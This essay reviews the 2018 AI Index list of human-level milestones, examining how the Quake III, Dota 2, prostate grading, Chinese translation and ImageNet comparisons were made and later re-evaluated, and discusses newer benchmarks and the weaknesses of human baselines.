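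Newer language tests require more knowledge and are harder to pass by guessing. MMLU-Pro has over 12,000 questions with ten options each, but 15 models had scored above 87% by early 2026. GPQA Diamond consists of PhD-level science questions, and the best systems have reached its human baseline. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, the leading models gained 30 percentage points in one year.

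Other tests require a system to complete a piece of work, which none of the 2018 language tests did. On SWE-bench Verified, where systems fix faults in real software, the best score rose from about 60% in 2024 to close to 100% in 2025. On OSWorld, where they operate a computer, the best score rose from roughly 12% to 66.3%.

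## Comparisons with human performance

The 2018 report lists 15 human-level milestones, ten of which are games. The first, the board game Othello, is listed under 1980, although the wins described there date from 1989 and 1997. The last four are from 2018. Shoham and colleagues warned that the tasks were highly specific and that the results gave no indication of whether a system could generalise to other tasks.

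The meaning of "human-level" varies from entry to entry. The chess entry compares the system with the world champion, and the skin cancer entry compares it with 21 dermatologists. The Ms. Pac-Man entry involves no human comparison, since the system reached the game's maximum score. In speech recognition, Microsoft and IBM had only come close to human parity.

Ten entries date from 2016 to 2018. The committee started the list in 2017 and may have searched recent years more thoroughly than earlier ones, so this cluster is not clear evidence that progress sharply accelerated. The committee also dated the win by DeepMind's AlphaGo Master over Ke Jie, the top-ranked Go player, to March 2017 instead of May. According to the chess entry, some computer scientists in the 1950s expected a machine to beat the world champion by 1967, 30 years before one did.

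### Capture the Flag

*Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) describes how DeepMind agents learned to play Capture the Flag in a modified version of the video game Quake III Arena. In Capture the Flag, each team tries to carry the other team's flag back to its own base. The agents learned by trial and error over about 450,000 games, playing with and against each other on randomly generated maps. They saw only the pixels on the screen and the game's points.

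The Quake III agents' human opponents were 40 people with experience of first-person video games. After two warm-up games, each person played seven five-minute games with randomly chosen teammates and opponents. Players did not know which of the others were agents, and they could not talk to each other. The "strong human players" in the milestone list were the top 20% of this group, or eight people. Quake III has professional players, so these eight were a modest standard.

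A pair of agents captured on average 16 more flags per game than a pair of people, partly because the agents had faster reflexes. They took 258 milliseconds to fire at an opponent who came into view, compared with 559 for people, and they hit 80% of the time, compared with 48% for people. When the researchers reduced the agents' accuracy to the human level, the agents still won more often. In a later version of the study, published in *Science* in 2019, agents trained with a delay of about a quarter of a second still beat strong human players in most games.

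The agents did worse against people who had time to prepare. Two professional games testers, who were allowed to talk to each other, studied the routes the agents used most on one complicated map and after six hours could beat them consistently. The agents did not adapt to opponents who had worked out how they played. On random maps, where the testers could not memorise routes, they won only 25% of games.

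### Dota 2

Dota 2 is a game for two teams of five, in which each player controls a "hero" with its own abilities. The 2018 entry reports that OpenAI Five, a team of five neural networks, beat amateurs under restrictions but lost to professionals. In the first amateur match, both sides had to use the same five heroes. OpenAI Five lost its matches against professionals in August 2018, at the game's annual world championship.

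On 13 April 2019, four months after the report came out, OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning Dota 2 world champions, by two games to none. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) lists the restrictions that remained. The match used 17 of the game's 117 heroes, which reduced the number of possible five-hero teams from about 168 million to 6,188. OpenAI also removed items that let a player control several units at once, and it wrote fixed rules for buying items. The networks received the state of the game as numbers, all at once, whereas a person has to click around the map to find the same information.

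OpenAI then let the public play against the system for four days. It won 99.4% of 7,257 games, but that figure includes 3,140 games that the human side abandoned. Without those, it won 4,075 of 4,117, or 99.0%. Twenty-nine teams won the other 42. An open contest is better evidence than a single match because thousands of teams can look for weaknesses, though this one still tested only the restricted game.

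### Grading prostate cancer

Pathologists grade prostate cancer by examining tumour tissue under a microscope, and the grade helps doctors choose a treatment. In *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm for Improving Gleason Scoring*, Nagpal, Foote and colleagues (2018) tested Google's system on slides from 331 patients. They measured accuracy as agreement with a specialist in urological cancers, who set the final grade after reading the comments of at least three other pathologists. The test could therefore show whether the system agreed with the specialists more closely than general pathologists did, but not whether it was better than the specialists.

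The system agreed with the reference grade on 70% of slides. The 29 general pathologists averaged 61%, but 19 of them graded only part of the set. The ten who graded every slide averaged 64%, with individual scores from 53% to 73%, and the system beat eight of them. The milestone list calls these ten "high-performing", but Nagpal and colleagues describe them only as the subgroup that reviewed the whole set.

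The researchers also left out some of the hardest cases. They excluded 49 of their initial 380 slides, including 20 that a specialist could not confidently diagnose. The pathologists worked from digital images and could not order extra stains or consult a colleague, as they could in a clinic.

Nagpal and colleagues measured how well the grades predicted what happened to patients, which is a more useful test. They used the c-index, which is roughly the chance that, of two patients, the one whose disease returned or progressed sooner had the worse grade. Random guessing would score 0.5. The system scored 0.65, slightly above the general pathologists' median of 0.63 and below the specialists' score of 0.69.

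All these slides came from prostates that surgeons had already removed, so the grades could affect only treatment after surgery. Nagpal and colleagues called for tests on biopsies, which doctors take before deciding whether to operate. Google researchers published such a test in *JAMA Oncology* in 2020. Their system agreed with specialists on about 72% of 498 biopsies that contained tumours, compared with 58% for general pathologists. This result supports the original finding, but both studies measured agreement with specialists, not whether patients lived longer.

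### Translating Chinese news

*Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018) defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the ratings of human and machine translations. Bilingual crowd workers saw one Chinese sentence and one English translation at a time, and rated from 0 to 100 how accurately the translation conveyed the meaning. Microsoft's best system averaged 69.0, and a new translation by people hired through an outside vendor averaged 68.5.

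The result depended heavily on the choice of human translation. The one supplied by the translation contest's organisers contained known errors and scored only 62.1, so the machine would have been superhuman by that standard. The public could not use the winning system, which combined the output of nine experimental models. Microsoft's public online translator scored 56.0.

The scores above come from three rounds of ratings on the same set of sentences, with mostly the same raters. Hassan and colleagues also tested three other sets of sentences, and the new human translation beat the best system on all three:

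| Set of sentences | Human translation | Microsoft's best system |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 68.6 | 67.9 |
| Third | 67.4 | 65.3 |
| Fourth | 66.6 | 65.2 |

None of these differences was significant on its own. If the human and machine translations were equally good, the human translation would come out ahead all three times with probability (½)³, or one in eight, so the pattern is only weak evidence against parity. But Graham (2019) pointed out in *Translationese in Machine Translation Evaluation* that a test with too few ratings will often miss a real difference, which Microsoft's definition would then count as parity.

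Microsoft released its translations and ratings, and two groups soon re-examined them. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, asked professional translators to choose between the human and machine versions. When judging the accuracy of single sentences, the translators preferred the human version in 86 cases and the machine version in 103, a difference that was not significant. When judging whole articles, they preferred the human version in 104 of 178 cases, a significant result. One article mentioned an app whose name the human translator always rendered as "WeChat Move the Car". Microsoft's system, which translated each sentence separately, rendered it as "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". A rater who saw only one of those sentences could not have noticed the inconsistency.

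The professionals also preferred the human version for the quality of its English, even in single sentences. Microsoft's raters had scored only accuracy of meaning.

Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, found a different problem. Half of the "Chinese" sentences were originally written in English, and the contest's organisers had translated them into Chinese. Translated text tends to be simpler than original text, which makes it easier for a machine to translate back. Toral and colleagues had five people rank the translations while viewing the neighbouring sentences. The human version ranked significantly higher for text first written in Chinese, while the machine ranked slightly, but not significantly, higher for text first written in English.

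The two professional translators saw a much wider gap between human and machine translation than the three bilingual researchers did. They also agreed with each other more often, though still only modestly. Their agreement was 0.25, compared with 0.13 for the researchers, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Together, the two re-evaluations are strong evidence that the milestone was declared too early. The contest's organisers have since changed their methods, and *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, 2025) reports the use of professional annotators and whole documents. Machines have nevertheless caught up with humans in much of the field. The organisers of a related contest, WMT (2025), described general translation between widely used languages as nearly human in quality, but said that specialist texts in areas such as law and finance were far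 from solved. A year later, *REBEAL* (2026) concluded that the human reference translations were no longer the best.

### The people behind the ImageNet baseline

According to the milestone list, the best system's error rate on ImageNet had fallen below 3% by 2016, compared with about 5% for people. The human figure comes from one annotator. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, who ran the contest, report in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2015) that this person practised on 500 photographs and then labelled 1,500 more with an error rate of 5.1%. A second annotator, who had practised less, labelled 258 photographs and got 12.0% wrong.

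The baseline depends far more on who does the labelling and how much they practise than on the number of photographs. The two annotators differ by nearly 7 points, while the standard error with 1,500 photographs is only about 0.6 points. Many of the 1,000 categories are dog breeds, which most people cannot tell apart without training.

Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) repeated the comparison more carefully in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*. They trained five people and gave credit for any correct label, since many photographs show more than one thing. Only the newest models, from 2020, matched the best of the five, and people were still better than the models at recognising inanimate objects. By this standard, machines reached human level about four years later than the list implies.

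### Better baselines and uneven ability

More recent guidance would have exposed some of these problems. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, developers should report the number of human participants, their qualifications and how they were recruited, as well as the conditions of the human test and any differences from the AI's. The prostate study would do fairly well on these points. The translation study would do worse, because it gives details of the raters but describes the translators, who were the human baseline, only as hired through a vendor. Companies have been slow to adopt such practices. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with the standard and found that they included many of the recommended details inconsistently and a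 few not at all.

Even with better baselines, comparisons would still be difficult because current models have different strengths and weaknesses from people. The 2026 edition of the AI Index reports human-level scores on PhD-level science questions but only 50.1% on reading analog clocks. A person who can answer the science questions can almost certainly tell the time, so a human-level score is weaker evidence of a model's other abilities than it would be of a person's.

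Kelly and colleagues (2026) looked for such gaps in *Humanity's First Exam*, a set of 544 questions that are easy for people. They built it from questions that at least one model had got wrong. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of each question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the errors.

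The drop to 86% could come from random errors rather than from particular questions the models cannot answer. A system with a 97% chance of success on each try would pass all five independent tries about 86% of the time, because 0.97⁵ ≈ 0.86. People make careless mistakes too, so a fair comparison would give them the same repeated test. The consistent score is still more useful to someone who wants to rely on a model, whatever causes the errors.

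Low scores on easy questions also need checking. While building *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception, researchers found that many apparent failures came from unclear questions. They rewrote those questions until independent annotators gave consistent answers.

### Whether milestone lists are useful

Milestones are easy to understand and hard to ignore. A reader who doesn't know what a BLEU score is can still understand that a program beat the world champions at a game. The 2018 list was also right about the direction of progress, since the Dota 2 system soon beat the best professionals and machine translation later caught up with people. The main problem with such a list is that it records successes but leaves out failed attempts and later corrections. The translation and ImageNet entries were dated years too early, which would have misled anyone who used the dates to estimate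 the speed of progress. The list would be much more reliable if the committee specified which people each system was compared with and revised the entries after re-evaluations.

The committee's warning about generalisation was mostly right, since none of the four systems from 2018 could do the others' tasks. It was slightly too strong because the Capture the Flag agents could play on unfamiliar maps and with unfamiliar human teammates, which is a limited kind of generalisation. However, the warning applied only to the systems, and one of the methods, the transformer behind Microsoft's translation models, turned out to be far more general.
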